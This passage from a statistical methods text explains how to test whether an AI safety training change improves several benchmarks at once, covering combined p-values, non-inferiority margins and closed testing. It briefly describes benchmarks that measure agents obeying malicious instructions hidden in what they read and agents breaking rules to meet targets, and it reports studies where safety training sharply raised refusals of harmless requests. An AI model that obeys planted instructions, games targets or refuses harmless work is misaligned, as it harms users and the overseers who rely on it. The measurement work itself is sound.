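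The standard deviation between the three runs was 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that with this much variation, an unpaired comparison would need about 11 runs per method to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect 3.2 points. These run counts are rough, because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

### Fisher's and Stouffer's methods

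The two classic methods for combining p-values assume that each one comes from a separate experiment. Fisher's method relies on the fact that if a null hypothesis is true and its p-value can take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, −2 ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. For K independent tests,

F = −2 Σₖ ln pₖ

therefore follows a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom. Stouffer's method converts each p-value to zₖ, the point on the standard normal curve with an area of pₖ above it, and calculates

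Z = Σₖ zₖ / √K

which follows the standard normal distribution if the tests are independent.

The signed rank p-values in the six-pair example are 0.031, 0.047 and 0.047. Fisher's method gives F = 19.2 with six degrees of freedom, so p is about 0.004. For Stouffer's method, the z values are 1.863, 1.676 and 1.676, which sum to 5.215, so Z = 3.01 and p is about 0.001. Flipping whole pairs gives p = 0.016.

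The first two p-values are too small because the same six coin tosses determine the results on all three benchmarks, so the three totals are correlated over the 64 possible patterns. The covariance of two totals is the sum, over pairs, of the product of their signed ranks. For A and B this is

5×3 + 4×6 + 6×1 + 2×5 + (−1)×4 + 3×(−2) = 45

Each total has a variance of 1² + 2² + … + 6² = 91, so the correlation between A and B is 45/91 = 0.49. The covariance is 36 for A and C and 24 for B and C, which gives correlations of 0.40 and 0.26. The variance of the combined total is therefore

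3 × 91 + 2 × (45 + 36 + 24) = 483

If the three benchmarks were independent, their total would have a variance of only 273, and the observed total of 53 would be 3.2 standard deviations above zero instead of the actual 2.4.

These correlations differ from the −0.24 for A and B found when discussing generalised least squares because the coin-toss calculation measures each difference from zero, where the differences would be centred if the change did nothing. The earlier calculation measured each difference from its benchmark's mean gain.

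The developer can use the correlations to correct Stouffer's method. Replacing √3 with √(3 + 2 × (0.49 + 0.40 + 0.26)), or 2.30, reduces Z to 2.26 and raises p to 0.012. The developer can also avoid the normal approximation by calculating F or Z for each of the 64 patterns. No other pattern gives an F or Z as high as the observed one, so both p-values become 1/64 = 0.016. Fisher's and Stouffer's statistics are therefore usable here, provided the developer doesn't compare them with the distributions for independent tests.

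*A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) warns that ignoring dependence between tests often severely distorts the error rate of Fisher's method. In the extreme case where three benchmarks are exact copies, testing at the 0.05 level gives a false alarm about 12% of the time with Fisher's method and about 17% with Stouffer's.

### Methods that tolerate dependence

Flipping whole pairs requires the score of every run. A reader who has only the published p-values needs a method that remains valid when the tests are related. The Bonferroni correction is valid however the tests are related, and it gives 0.094 in the example.

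The Simes method is less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by K, the second smallest by K/2 and so on, then takes the lowest result. In the example, the three results are 0.094, 0.070 and 0.047, so the combined p-value is 0.047. *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* (2024) notes that this method is valid for independent tests and for many, but not all, kinds of dependence between tests.

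The Cauchy combination converts each p-value to tan(π(0.5 − p)), averages the results and converts the average back to a p-value. In the example, the combined p-value is 0.040. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) explains that the method uses an unusual property of the Cauchy distribution. The average of several standard Cauchy variables has the same distribution as each of them, whether the variables are independent or always equal.

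This doesn't guarantee that the method is valid between those extremes. *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (2023) proves that it works for normally distributed test statistics that aren't perfectly correlated, but only as the significance level approaches zero. At the 0.05 level it is an approximation. A related method takes the harmonic mean of the p-values and also gives 0.040 here, but it needs a correction even when the tests are independent. In simulations, both methods have rejected the null hypothesis too often under some kinds of dependence.

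| Method | p-value in the six-pair example | Dependence between benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 0.001 | none allowed |
| Fisher | 0.004 | none allowed |
| Stouffer, corrected for correlation | 0.012 | normal statistics with known correlations |
| Flipping whole pairs | 0.016 | any kind |
| Cauchy combination | 0.040 | many kinds, approximately |
| Simes | 0.047 | many kinds |
| Bonferroni | 0.094 | any kind |

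With the methods that use only p-values, agreement between benchmarks lowers the combined p-value very little. If all three p-values were 0.047, the Simes and Cauchy methods would both return 0.047. That is the right answer when the benchmarks are copies of one another, and a method that doesn't use the correlations must still be valid in that case. Flipping whole pairs gives a smaller p-value because it uses the scores, which show how correlated the benchmarks actually were. None of the methods in the table can correct an error common to all the benchmarks.

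### The effective number of benchmarks

The effect of correlation can be expressed as a number of benchmarks. Suppose K benchmark results each have a variance of 1, and the average correlation between two of them is r. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs of benchmarks, so the sum of the results has variance K + K(K − 1)r. Dividing by K² gives the variance of their average:

(1 + (K − 1)r)/K

The average of m uncorrelated results has variance 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of benchmarks:

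m = K/(1 + (K − 1)r)

In the six-pair example, the three coin-toss correlations average 0.38, so m = 3/1.77, or about 1.7. In the equally weighted test, the three benchmarks provide less evidence than two uncorrelated ones would.

The loss is much greater for a large set of benchmarks. OpenAI has used a set of more than 50. With 50 benchmarks and an average correlation of 0.3, m = 50/15.7, or about 3.2. Adding another 50 with the same average correlation would raise m by less than 0.1, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here.

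Suppose each of the 50 results is half a standard deviation above zero. If they were independent, their average would be 3.5 of its own standard deviations above zero, with a one-sided p-value of 0.0002. If each pair had a correlation of 0.3, the average would be only 0.9 standard deviations above zero, with a p-value of 0.19.

In the formula, r is the correlation between the errors that run-to-run variation causes in the benchmark results. Correlations between benchmark scores across different models are easier to find, but they reflect differences between models rather than between runs. Three factors account for most of the variation in eight safety benchmarks, which suggests that the benchmarks overlap but doesn't give r for a particular training change.

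Estimating r from a small experiment is difficult. In the six-pair example, the correlations around the mean gains are −0.24, −0.49 and −0.56. Putting their average into the formula gives three benchmarks an effective number of about 22. An effective number above K is possible, because negatively correlated errors partly cancel, but six pairs are too few to support this one. The figure of 1.7 avoids this problem because it describes how the totals vary over the 64 coin-toss patterns, which the developer can list in full. It isn't an estimate of how much the benchmarks overlap, since a real gain on all three would also raise the coin-toss correlations.

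### Whether disagreement means independence

Some safety benchmarks appear to have nothing in common. Li, Fung and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks for agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending emails (*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, 2026). AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a target.

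Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every benchmark ranks the models in the same order and 0 if every model has the same total rank. For the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10 and the p-value was 0.94. Four unrelated rankings would give an average W of 1/4, so these benchmarks agreed slightly less than chance would predict. With no ties, a W of 0.10 would mean an average rank correlation of (4 × 0.10 − 1)/3 = −0.2.

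Li and colleagues interpret this as consistent with four independent dimensions of safety. But noise could also produce a low W, because two noisy measurements of the same thing may rank models quite differently. The size of this effect depends on each benchmark's reliability, the correlation between two repeated measurements with it. Chang and colleagues corrected for it with a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

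true correlation = observed correlation / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. If two benchmarks have a true correlation of 0.8 but each has a reliability of only 0.5, their observed correlation will be about 0.4.

The InjecAgent scores barely distinguished the models. Ten of the eleven scored zero, and Grok 4.20 failed one of 50 cases. A ranking with ten models tied for first can't agree closely with any other ranking. AgentHarm also used 50 tasks, and all the models except Grok scored between 4% and 20%. The 95% confidence intervals for the lowest and highest of those scores overlap, so much of the order could be due to chance.

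AgentDojo disagrees with the other benchmarks, and noise is an unlikely explanation because its rankings in four simulated workspaces, including banking and travel, had correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 with one another. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every AgentDojo test, while Grok had the lowest failure rate, at 40%. On ODCV-Bench, Grok had the highest failure rate and Claude Opus 4.6 the lowest. The correlation between the two benchmarks was −0.53 (p = 0.016). This isn't significant after a correction for six comparisons, but it suggests a real trade-off rather than independence.

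The low W therefore probably reflects both uninformative rankings and real disagreement. It doesn't justify setting r to zero when testing a training change, because the ranking of models from different developers is weak evidence of whether an unlucky training run would lower several benchmark scores together. A developer could check this by training the baseline several times and seeing whether its benchmark scores rise and fall together.

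### Which results to swap together

Even a test that allows for correlated benchmarks can count too many independent units. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studied a game in which a model can pay to discover a danger facing another player and then post a warning. One experiment compared signed and anonymous warnings across thirteen models. Each model played three replicates of 15 matched episodes. Malenfant calculated the difference between the two conditions on six measures, including how often the players succeeded as a team. The test statistic squares the average difference for each model and measure, then sums the squares, so changes in either direction count.

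Malenfant tested this statistic in two ways, keeping the six measures together in both. The first test swapped the signed and anonymous labels separately in each of the 39 combinations of model and replicate, which assumes that the models' results are independent. Its p-value was below 0.0001. The second test swapped the labels for a whole replicate at once, as it should if something about a replicate affected all thirteen models alike. Three replicates allow only eight assignments of the labels, and the p-value was 0.25.

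The second test's p-value of 0.25 is the lowest it could have given, as with Du's three training seeds, so it is not evidence that signing the warnings had no effect. The p-value below 0.0001 is not secure evidence of an effect either, because it depends on an assumption of independence, and three replicates are too few to check that assumption.

*OPINE-World* (2026), a study of agents learning to play games, follows the principle that a test should use the unit that generated the variation, so it does not count the actions or levels within one run as independent observations. In the six-pair example, that unit is the pair, because each pair had its own coin toss. If one toss had decided the assignment for pairs 1 to 3 and another for pairs 4 to 6, only four patterns would be possible, and the p-value could not be below 0.25.

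## Ruling out a loss on one benchmark when others gain

The coherent signed rank statistic adds up results across benchmarks, so gains on some can outweigh a loss on another. The offset variant of the six-pair example shows how completely this can happen. It reverses every sign on benchmark C, so the changed model answers fewer harmless requests than its baseline in five of the six pairs. It also adds benchmark D, a second test of refusing harmful requests.

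| Pair | A | B | C | D | Pair score without D | Pair score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | +3 | −1 | +4 | 7 | 11 |
| 2 | +4 | +6 | +2 | +3 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | +6 | +1 | −4 | +2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | +2 | +5 | −3 | +1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | −1 | +4 | −6 | +6 | −3 | 3 |
| 6 | +3 | −2 | −5 | +5 | −4 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 17 | −17 | 21 | 19 | 40 |

With A, B and the reversed C, the total is 19. Eleven of the 64 coin-toss patterns give a total at least that high, so p = 11/64 = 0.17. Adding D makes all six pair scores positive and lowers p to 1/64 = 0.016, the same as in the original example, where all three benchmarks improved. The average of the four scores rises by 1.7 points while C falls by 2.8.

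The rejection is sound because A, B and D are good evidence that the change helps some runs, but it does not rule out a loss on another benchmark. Giving harmless requests half the total weight would raise the p-value to 31/64 = 0.48 and prevent the rejection here. Even with that weighting, consistent gains on the other benchmarks could outweigh a less consistent loss on C.

### A safety gain paid for in refusals

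Real training changes can involve much larger trade-offs. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two small Llama models on jailbreak prompts, each paired with one of the model's own safe responses. To choose the prompts, they collected 64 responses to each of 5,000 candidates and had three judge models vote on whether each response was harmful. They kept the prompts that drew a harmful response at least once but not every time. One version of the training used the hardest half of these prompts, and another used a random half.

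On the 8-billion-parameter model, the success rate of jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak collection fell from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%. On two sets of harmless prompts that only looked like jailbreaks, refusals rose from 20–22% to 74–84%. Refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32–36%.

Gupta and colleagues also trained a control model on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts. It refused 28–32% of the jailbreak-like harmless prompts, so fine-tuning in general accounts for only about 10 points of the increase. The remaining 50 or so points far exceed the differences of a few points that Chang and colleagues found between identically trained models. The pattern was stronger in the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, where refusals rose from 14–22% to 90–94%.

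Compared with the control, training on the hardest prompts raised scores on three safety benchmarks by 11, 4 and 7 points and lowered them on three sets of harmless prompts by 51, 52 and 27. A plain average of the six would show the problem as an 18-point fall. The coherent signed rank statistic is less sensitive to these losses because it ranks each benchmark separately, so a consistent loss of 52 points has no more influence than a consistent gain of 4. If a developer repeated the experiment in six pairs, saw gains and losses on the same benchmarks in every pair, and combined the three safety benchmarks with only one set of harmless prompts, the pair scores would average +7 and the test would very probably reject the null hypothesis.

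An average can also hide a large trade-off when the gain and the loss are about equal. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned a Mistral model on three ordinary tasks in turn, mixing in 500 safety examples to preserve its safety. When they trained it directly on the approved responses to those examples, it fulfilled 51.1 points fewer harmful requests than the original model but refused 53.4 points more harmless ones. When they trained it only to match the original model's predictions on the same examples, it fulfilled 5.4 points fewer harmful requests and refused 5.1 points more harmless ones. If both benchmarks are scored so that higher is better, their average falls by about 1 point with the first method and rises by about 0.2 with the second, a small difference given how much more the first method changed the model's behavior.

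Mixing in harmless examples reduced refusals of harmless prompts in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. They alternated the jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless prompts written in the same style, each paired with a helpful response. On the larger model, refusals fell to 30–51% for jailbreak-like harmless prompts and 14–17% for plain harmless prompts. Jailbreak success rose again, but only to 5.1% with the hardest prompts and 7.9% with the random ones.

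The best of these over-refusal results did not hold on a second benchmark. The mixed version with random jailbreaks refused 30.0% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, slightly less than the 30.5% for a control with matched compute. On similar prompts from another collection, WildGuardMix, it refused 39.8%, compared with 24.2% for the control. The harmless training examples had come from WildJailbreak, so the model may have learned to recognise that collection's style. A developer who had checked only WildJailbreak would have concluded that the mixing had removed the problem.

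Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar result in models that point to objects in images. They trained the models to refuse harmful requests and included harmless examples to limit over-refusal. The trained models refused at most 5.3% of harmless requests of the kinds covered in training. But on MOSSBench, a separate benchmark, one model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. A check for losses therefore needs harmless prompts from sources that the developer did not use in training.

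### The largest p-value

The intersection-union test does not let gains on some benchmarks offset a loss on another. The developer tests each benchmark separately and claims success only if every one passes, so the overall p-value is the largest of the individual p-values. In the original six-pair example, that is 3/64 = 0.047. In the offset variant, the positive ranks on C add up to only 2. Of the 64 possible sign patterns, 62 give a sum at least that high, so the overall p-value is 62/64 = 0.97, however strong the results on A, B and D.

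The test needs no correction for the number of benchmarks. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, give the short proof. If the claim is false, there is at least one benchmark on which the change brings no improvement. Call it k*. The developer claims success only when all the benchmarks pass, and k* is one of them, so

P(all benchmarks pass) ≤ P(benchmark k* passes) ≤ 0.05

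The proof doesn't use the correlations between benchmarks, so it holds whatever they are. Adding a benchmark makes the test harder to pass without adding a chance of a false alarm. As with the coherent test, a pass establishes a gain in at least some runs. A claim about the average needs a further assumption, such as that the differences are symmetric about their average.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts this reasoning for medicines. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022) describes diseases in which a drug must improve two or more features before it counts as effective. For migraine, these may be freedom from pain two hours after the dose and freedom from the patient's most bothersome symptom other than pain. FDA also warns about composite endpoints, which count a patient as affected if any one of several events occurs. A composite can show a benefit even if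 the drug makes a more important event, such as death, more common.

The test also works for a score that should be neither too high nor too low. In *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, Berger and Hsu apply it to generic drugs, which must be practically equivalent to the brand-name version. A developer who has chosen an acceptable range of refusal rates for borderline requests could test whether the rate is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and require both tests to pass.

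### How much loss to tolerate

Many safety training changes are meant to improve refusals of harmful requests without changing how the model handles harmless ones. If such a change works exactly as intended, C stays the same, and the change fails the intersection-union test at least 95% of the time. A non-inferiority test requires only that any loss on benchmark k be smaller than its margin, εₖ.

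The developer adds the margin to every paired difference and then runs the usual one-sided test. With a margin of 1 point in the original example, the difference of −1 on A becomes zero and drops out, and the differences of −2 on B and C become −1, the smallest in absolute value on each benchmark. All three p-values are then 2/64 = 0.031. In the offset variant, the p-value for C is still 60/64, and C would pass only if the developer had declared a loss of more than 5 points tolerable.

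Medical researchers have long debated these margins. Trials often compare a new drug with an existing one, and the FDA's guidance on such trials, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), uses two margins. M1 is the whole effect that the existing drug is assumed to have over a placebo, so a new drug that is worse than the existing one by less than M1 still does some good. M2 is a smaller margin, the largest loss that doctors would consider acceptable.

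M2 depends on judgement, and drug companies have objected to that. In comments on the 2010 draft, EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, called the choice of M2 subjective and often poorly understood. It proposed that meeting M1 should be enough to show a drug works. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, companies complained that the definition of M2 was vague, but the FDA did not replace it in the final version.

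EFSPI's proposal would not help much with safety training. If earlier training had raised a model's resistance to jailbreaks by 20 points, a margin based on M1 would allow a new change to erase almost all of that gain. A developer needs a margin closer to M2, even though choosing one is subjective. Side effects are a closer medical parallel to over-refusal, and the draft guideline on non-inferiority from EMA, the European medicines regulator, covers tests that a drug's risks are no worse.

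The margin is easier to judge when converted into a number of refusals. For a service that receives 10 million harmless requests a day, a margin of 1 point allows up to 100,000 more refusals daily. Developers have an interest in wide margins because they let more changes pass. Developers should therefore publish the margins before the results, and people who depend on the model for harmless requests should have some say in setting them.

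Small tolerated losses can also accumulate. If each of ten successive changes lowers the score by 0.9 points and the margin is 1 point, every change is acceptable, but the model ends up 9 points worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing each new version with a fixed reference model or setting a limit on the total tolerated loss.

### A gain somewhere and no serious loss anywhere

A change that worsened every benchmark score by half a point could still pass non-inferiority tests with 1-point margins, so passing on every benchmark is not evidence of improvement. In 2001, Daniel Bloch, Tze Leung Lai and Pascale Tubert-Bitter proposed a test that requires non-inferiority on every endpoint and a gain on at least one.

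This too is an intersection-union test. It requires a test for a gain to succeed and every endpoint to pass its non-inferiority test. Each of these tests uses the full 0.05 level, but the test for a gain has to account for the number of endpoints on which the gain might appear. Tamhane and Dmitrienko compare several ways of doing this. Bloch and colleagues used Hotelling's T-squared, while Perlman and Wu (2004), in *A Note on One-Sided Tests with Multiple Endpoints*, used a one-sided likelihood ratio test. Tamhane and Logan used the largest t statistic, with a cut-off made stricter to account for the number of endpoints.

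Tamhane and Dmitrienko apply the last version to a 24-week trial of an Alzheimer's drug with 328 patients. The t statistics were 2.45 for a test of mental abilities and 1.65 for a doctor's overall impression. If the drug had needed a significant gain on both, each statistic would have had to reach 1.97, and the drug would have failed. The combined rule required only one gain to reach 2.25, and the first did. It also required both non-inferiority statistics to reach 1.97, and they were 3.43 and 2.47. The drug therefore passed, with a gain on mental abilities and no serious loss on the doctor's impression.

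Statisticians disagree about whether the cut-off for a gain may be lowered when the treatment must also pass non-inferiority tests. A treatment that does nothing is unlikely to pass strict non-inferiority tests, so a lower cut-off can still keep the error rate at the intended level. Joachim Röhmel and colleagues objected that there is no clinical justification for making the significance of a gain depend on the margin for a loss. Logan and Tamhane replied that passing a stricter margin makes a benefit more credible. A developer can avoid the dispute by keeping the higher cut-off and accepting some loss of power.

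In the six-pair example, the result depends on which test is used for the gain. With the Bonferroni correction, the p-value for a gain on at least one benchmark is 0.094, so the combined rule fails. With the coherent signed rank test, that p-value is 1/64, and the largest p-value among all the conditions is 2/64 = 0.031, so the rule passes. The separate tests are still needed because a gain in the coherent test could hide a loss on one benchmark.

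| Rule | Original example (A, B, C) | Offset variant (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent signed rank test alone | 1/64 = 0.016 | 1/64 = 0.016 |
| Coherent test, plus no loss of 1 point or more | 2/64 = 0.031 | 60/64 = 0.94 |
| Improvement on every benchmark | 3/64 = 0.047 | 62/64 = 0.97 |

Spotify's rule for A/B tests has the same structure. In the version that Schultzberg and colleagues analyse first, the company releases a feature if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior. Spotify tests each of S success metrics at level 0.05/S and each guardrail at level 0.05.

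Spotify's complete rule also requires that no metric be significantly worse and that no check on the experiment itself fail, such as a check that the two groups of users are the intended sizes. These conditions can only make a wrong release less likely, but the first conflicts with the margins. Suppose a guardrail has a margin of 1 point and the true loss is half a point. In a large enough experiment, the guardrail will be both significantly non-inferior and significantly worse, so the rule will block the release over a loss that the margin was meant to allow. A developer who copied this condition would need to decide whether a small but statistically significant loss is acceptable.

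### Looking for harm and ruling it out

A developer might instead look for evidence that the change had opposite effects on different benchmarks. Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for this in 1985, for trials in which a treatment might help some groups of patients and harm others. Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles (2014) explain in *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* that effects that differ in size between groups are common and often unimportant, but effects with opposite signs mean that the groups need different treatment.

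The null hypothesis is that all the true effects have the same sign. If dₖ is the estimated effect in group k and sₖ its standard error, the statistic is the smaller of two sums, one over the groups that gained and one over the groups that lost:

Q = min( Σ gains dₖ²/sₖ² , Σ losses dₖ²/sₖ² )

Q is large only if there is strong evidence of both gains and losses. With four groups, the cut-off at the 0.05 level is 5.43. In the offset variant, the sum for the gains on A, B and D is 36, and the sum for the loss on C is 5.6, which gives a p-value of 0.046.

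That is weaker evidence than it appears. The test assumes that the groups contain different patients and that the standard errors are accurate. Here the same twelve models produced all the scores, and six pairs give only rough standard errors. If we use the standard deviations from the coin-toss patterns instead, the sum for C falls to 3.2 and p rises to 0.15. Steven Piantadosi and Gail later developed a test based on the largest gain and the largest loss. It is supposed to be more powerful when only a few groups are harmed, but it was also designed for separate groups.

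A nonsignificant result from such a test does not rule out a loss. Bayman and colleagues reanalysed a 1,001-patient trial of cooling the body during surgery for a burst brain aneurysm. Among men, 69% of the cooled patients and 57% of the others had a good outcome. Among women, 64% of the cooled patients and 66% of the others did. The effect of cooling differed significantly between the sexes (p = 0.03), but the Gail-Simon test was not significant (p > 0.2). The data were compatible with cooling harming women slightly, helping them slightly or making no difference.

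The SAS statistics manual's page *Gail-Simon Test for Qualitative Interactions* includes a one-sided version of the test. Its null hypothesis is that every difference is positive, and a small p-value indicates that some are negative. The burden of proof is therefore on the person who suspects harm, whereas in a non-inferiority test the developer has to show that any loss is smaller than the margin.

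A "no detected harm" rule blocks a change only if the whole confidence interval for its effect lies below −ε, while a non-inferiority rule accepts a change only if the whole interval lies above −ε. A noisier experiment gives a wider interval, which makes the first rule easier to pass and the second harder. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the true loss is 0.20, the margin ε is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The "no detected harm" rule accepts this change 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule accepts it less than 0.1% of the time.

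They then simulated the choice between an old model and an updated one on up to 32 slices (separate parts of the test data, such as languages or tasks). Each slice had 512 examples. The updated model gained 8 points on every slice but one, where it lost 2.2 points, more than the 2-point margin. The table gives the percentage of 20,000 simulated trials in which each rule led to the updated model's release.

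| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss is within the margin | 41.2 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| No detected harm | 92.7 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| Non-inferiority on every slice | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The "no detected harm" rule gets worse with more slices because it corrects for multiple testing. Dividing the significance level by 32 makes the rule less likely to block good models by mistake, but it also means the rule needs much stronger evidence of harm to block any model. The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction and stays below its 5% limit.

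The 99.7% is for a model only 0.2 points beyond its margin, which few people would consider a serious failure. Larger losses are easier to detect, but with 32 slices and the same settings, a 5-point loss on one slice would go undetected about a third of the time. All these figures apply to one finished model, not to what a training change would do in new runs.

### The cost of requiring every benchmark to pass

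These rules can block useful changes. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation settings, a model that really gained 1 point on every slice would pass the non-inferiority rule about 96% of the time with one slice, but only about 24% of the time with 32 independent slices. Each test is reasonable on its own, but the model has to pass all of them, and each added slice is another chance of an unlucky result.

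Schultzberg and colleagues show the same effect at Spotify's scale. If each of ten independent guardrails has 80% power, all ten pass together less than 11% of the time, even when the change has harmed none of them. Their remedy is to plan for the combined decision. To limit the risk of missing a good change to β, an experiment with G guardrails should allow each test a risk of only

β/(G + 1)

where the extra 1 stands for the test of success. With ten guardrails and β = 0.2, every test needs 98.2% power, which takes about 2.3 times as much data as 80% power. The formula assumes the worst about how the tests are related, so positively correlated guardrails need less. In medicine, Tamhane and Dmitrienko put the increase in patients at 29% for two endpoints with a correlation of 0.2, and at 58% for four weakly correlated endpoints.

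Without enough data, a gate of this kind can be impossible to pass. Zhang and colleagues tried theirs on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and it rejected every update in all their runs. Each of the ten digits had only 35 to 37 test examples, and their method makes very few assumptions about the scores, so with a margin of 3 points, an update needed an observed gain of about 38 points on every digit. The old model was already about 95% accurate, so even a perfect update would have failed. By their formula, an update that changed nothing would have needed roughly 30,000 examples per digit to pass 80% of the time, though less cautious methods need far fewer.

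Some statisticians would relax the rule instead. The error rate reaches 5% only in the worst case, where a treatment has no effect on one endpoint and an enormous effect on all the others. If a change does nothing and three benchmarks are independent, it passes all three by chance only about once in 8,000 trials. Tamhane and Dmitrienko consider the worst case clinically implausible, because treatments seldom affect related endpoints so differently, and they describe proposals to exclude it from the null hypothesis. In safety training, however, the worst case is quite realistic. Gupta and colleagues' changes nearly eliminated some jailbreaks but made over-refusal several times more common, and a relaxed test would protect least against that combination.

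The FDA also rejects testing each endpoint at 0.06 or 0.07 to make up for the lost power. It advises thinking carefully before requiring success on more than two endpoints. A developer can follow that advice without ignoring any benchmark by combining those that measure the same concern. In the offset variant, A, B and D could form one test for harmful requests, and C could have its own non-inferiority test. If the tests were independent and each had 80% power, two would both pass 64% of the time, compared with 41% for four. The change would still fail because of C. However, a gain on plainly harmful requests could mask a loss on jailbreaks in the combined test, which is acceptable only if the developer considers the gain a fair exchange for the loss.

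Sometimes the objection is to the size of the margin. A developer might believe that a large reduction in jailbreaks is worth 5 more points of over-refusal. The rule allows that choice if the developer sets the margin above 5 points beforehand and defends it openly.

Blocking a change also has a drawback when the existing model is unsafe, because users keep a model with a known weakness. But a developer whose first version failed could test a revision like Gupta and colleagues' mixed training, which kept much of the reduction in jailbreaks with far less over-refusal. The revision needs fresh test data, or a plan that allows for several attempts. In another of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, 100 candidate models all lost slightly more than the margin. Releasing any candidate that passed an ordinary 5% test led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Dividing the significance level by the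 number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

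## From an overall verdict to single benchmarks

When the coherent signed rank test rejects its combined null hypothesis, it doesn't show which benchmarks improved. Reporting every benchmark whose own p-value is below 0.05 can then produce too many false positives.

This is an error because the combined test limits false claims only when the change improves nothing. Suppose a change greatly improves five benchmarks and does nothing for ten others. With enough pairs, the combined test will almost always correctly reject. If the developer then tests each of the other ten benchmarks at the 0.05 level, and those ten are independent, the chance of at least one false claim among them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

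The familywise error rate is the probability of claiming at least one improvement that isn't real. A method controls it at 5% if this probability is at most 5% no matter which benchmarks, if any, really improved.

### Holm's procedure

The Bonferroni correction controls the familywise error rate, but Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, gave a method that can support more claims with the same control. The developer sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/K, the second with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, up to 0.05 for the last. The developer stops at the first p-value above its threshold and can claim an improvement only on the benchmarks before it.

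To see why this is valid, suppose m of the benchmarks did not improve. By the Bonferroni argument, the chance that at least one of their p-values is at or below 0.05/m is at most 5%. If none is, the procedure makes no false claim, because at most K − m benchmarks can come before the first of these m. That benchmark's threshold is therefore no higher than 0.05/m, and the procedure stops there at the latest.

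In one of Holm's examples, with ten independent tests, four effects are very large, two are moderate and four are zero. The Bonferroni correction detects both moderate effects 44% of the time, and Holm's procedure detects both 57% of the time. Holm's procedure does better because it applies the strictest thresholds to the very large effects, which leaves looser ones for the moderate effects. In the six-pair example, even the smallest p-value misses the Bonferroni threshold, so Holm's procedure allows no claims.

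### Closed testing

Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published a more general method, closed testing, in 1976. The developer runs a combined test at the full 0.05 level on every possible group of benchmarks. The null hypothesis for each group is that the change improves none of its benchmarks. The developer may claim a gain on benchmark A only if the test rejects the null hypothesis for every group that contains A, including A alone.

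With three benchmarks there are seven groups. The table applies the coherent signed rank test to each one in the six-pair example.

| Group | Pair scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 6, 2, −1, 3 | 2/64 = 0.031 |
| B | 3, 6, 1, 5, 4, −2 | 3/64 = 0.047 |
| C | 1, −2, 4, 3, 6, 5 | 3/64 = 0.047 |
| AB | 8, 10, 7, 7, 3, 1 | 1/64 = 0.016 |
| AC | 6, 2, 10, 5, 5, 8 | 1/64 = 0.016 |
| BC | 4, 4, 5, 8, 10, 3 | 1/64 = 0.016 |
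| ABC | 9, 8, 11, 10, 9, 6 | 1/64 = 0.016 |

All seven p-values are below 0.05, so the developer can claim all three gains at the 5% level. As with the combined test, each claim is that the change would raise that score in at least some runs.

The seven tests need no correction because the test for one group is enough to limit the chance of a false claim. That group contains all the benchmarks that the change did not improve. The developer doesn't know which group it is, but its test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time. A false claim about any benchmark in the group requires that test to reject, so the chance of making even one false claim is also at most 5%. If the change improved only A, for example, a false claim about B or C would require the BC test to reject. This holds whatever the correlations between benchmarks, provided each group's test is valid.

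Holm's procedure is itself a form of closed testing. *A Stagewise Rejective Multiple Test Procedure Based on a Modified Bonferroni Test* (Hommel, 1988) explains that it results from using the Bonferroni test for every group. For ABC, the Bonferroni test gives a p-value of 0.094, while the coherent test gives 0.016. Holm's procedure therefore supports no claims here, while closed testing with the coherent test supports three, and the choice of group test accounts for the whole difference.

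The intersection-union test would also have supported all three gains, but it can only support all of them or none. Suppose that on B, pair 1 had gained 2 points instead of 3, and pair 6 had lost 3 instead of 2. B's own p-value would be 5/64 = 0.078, so the intersection-union test would support none of the gains. With closed testing, the developer could still claim gains on A and C.

### When only the p-values are available

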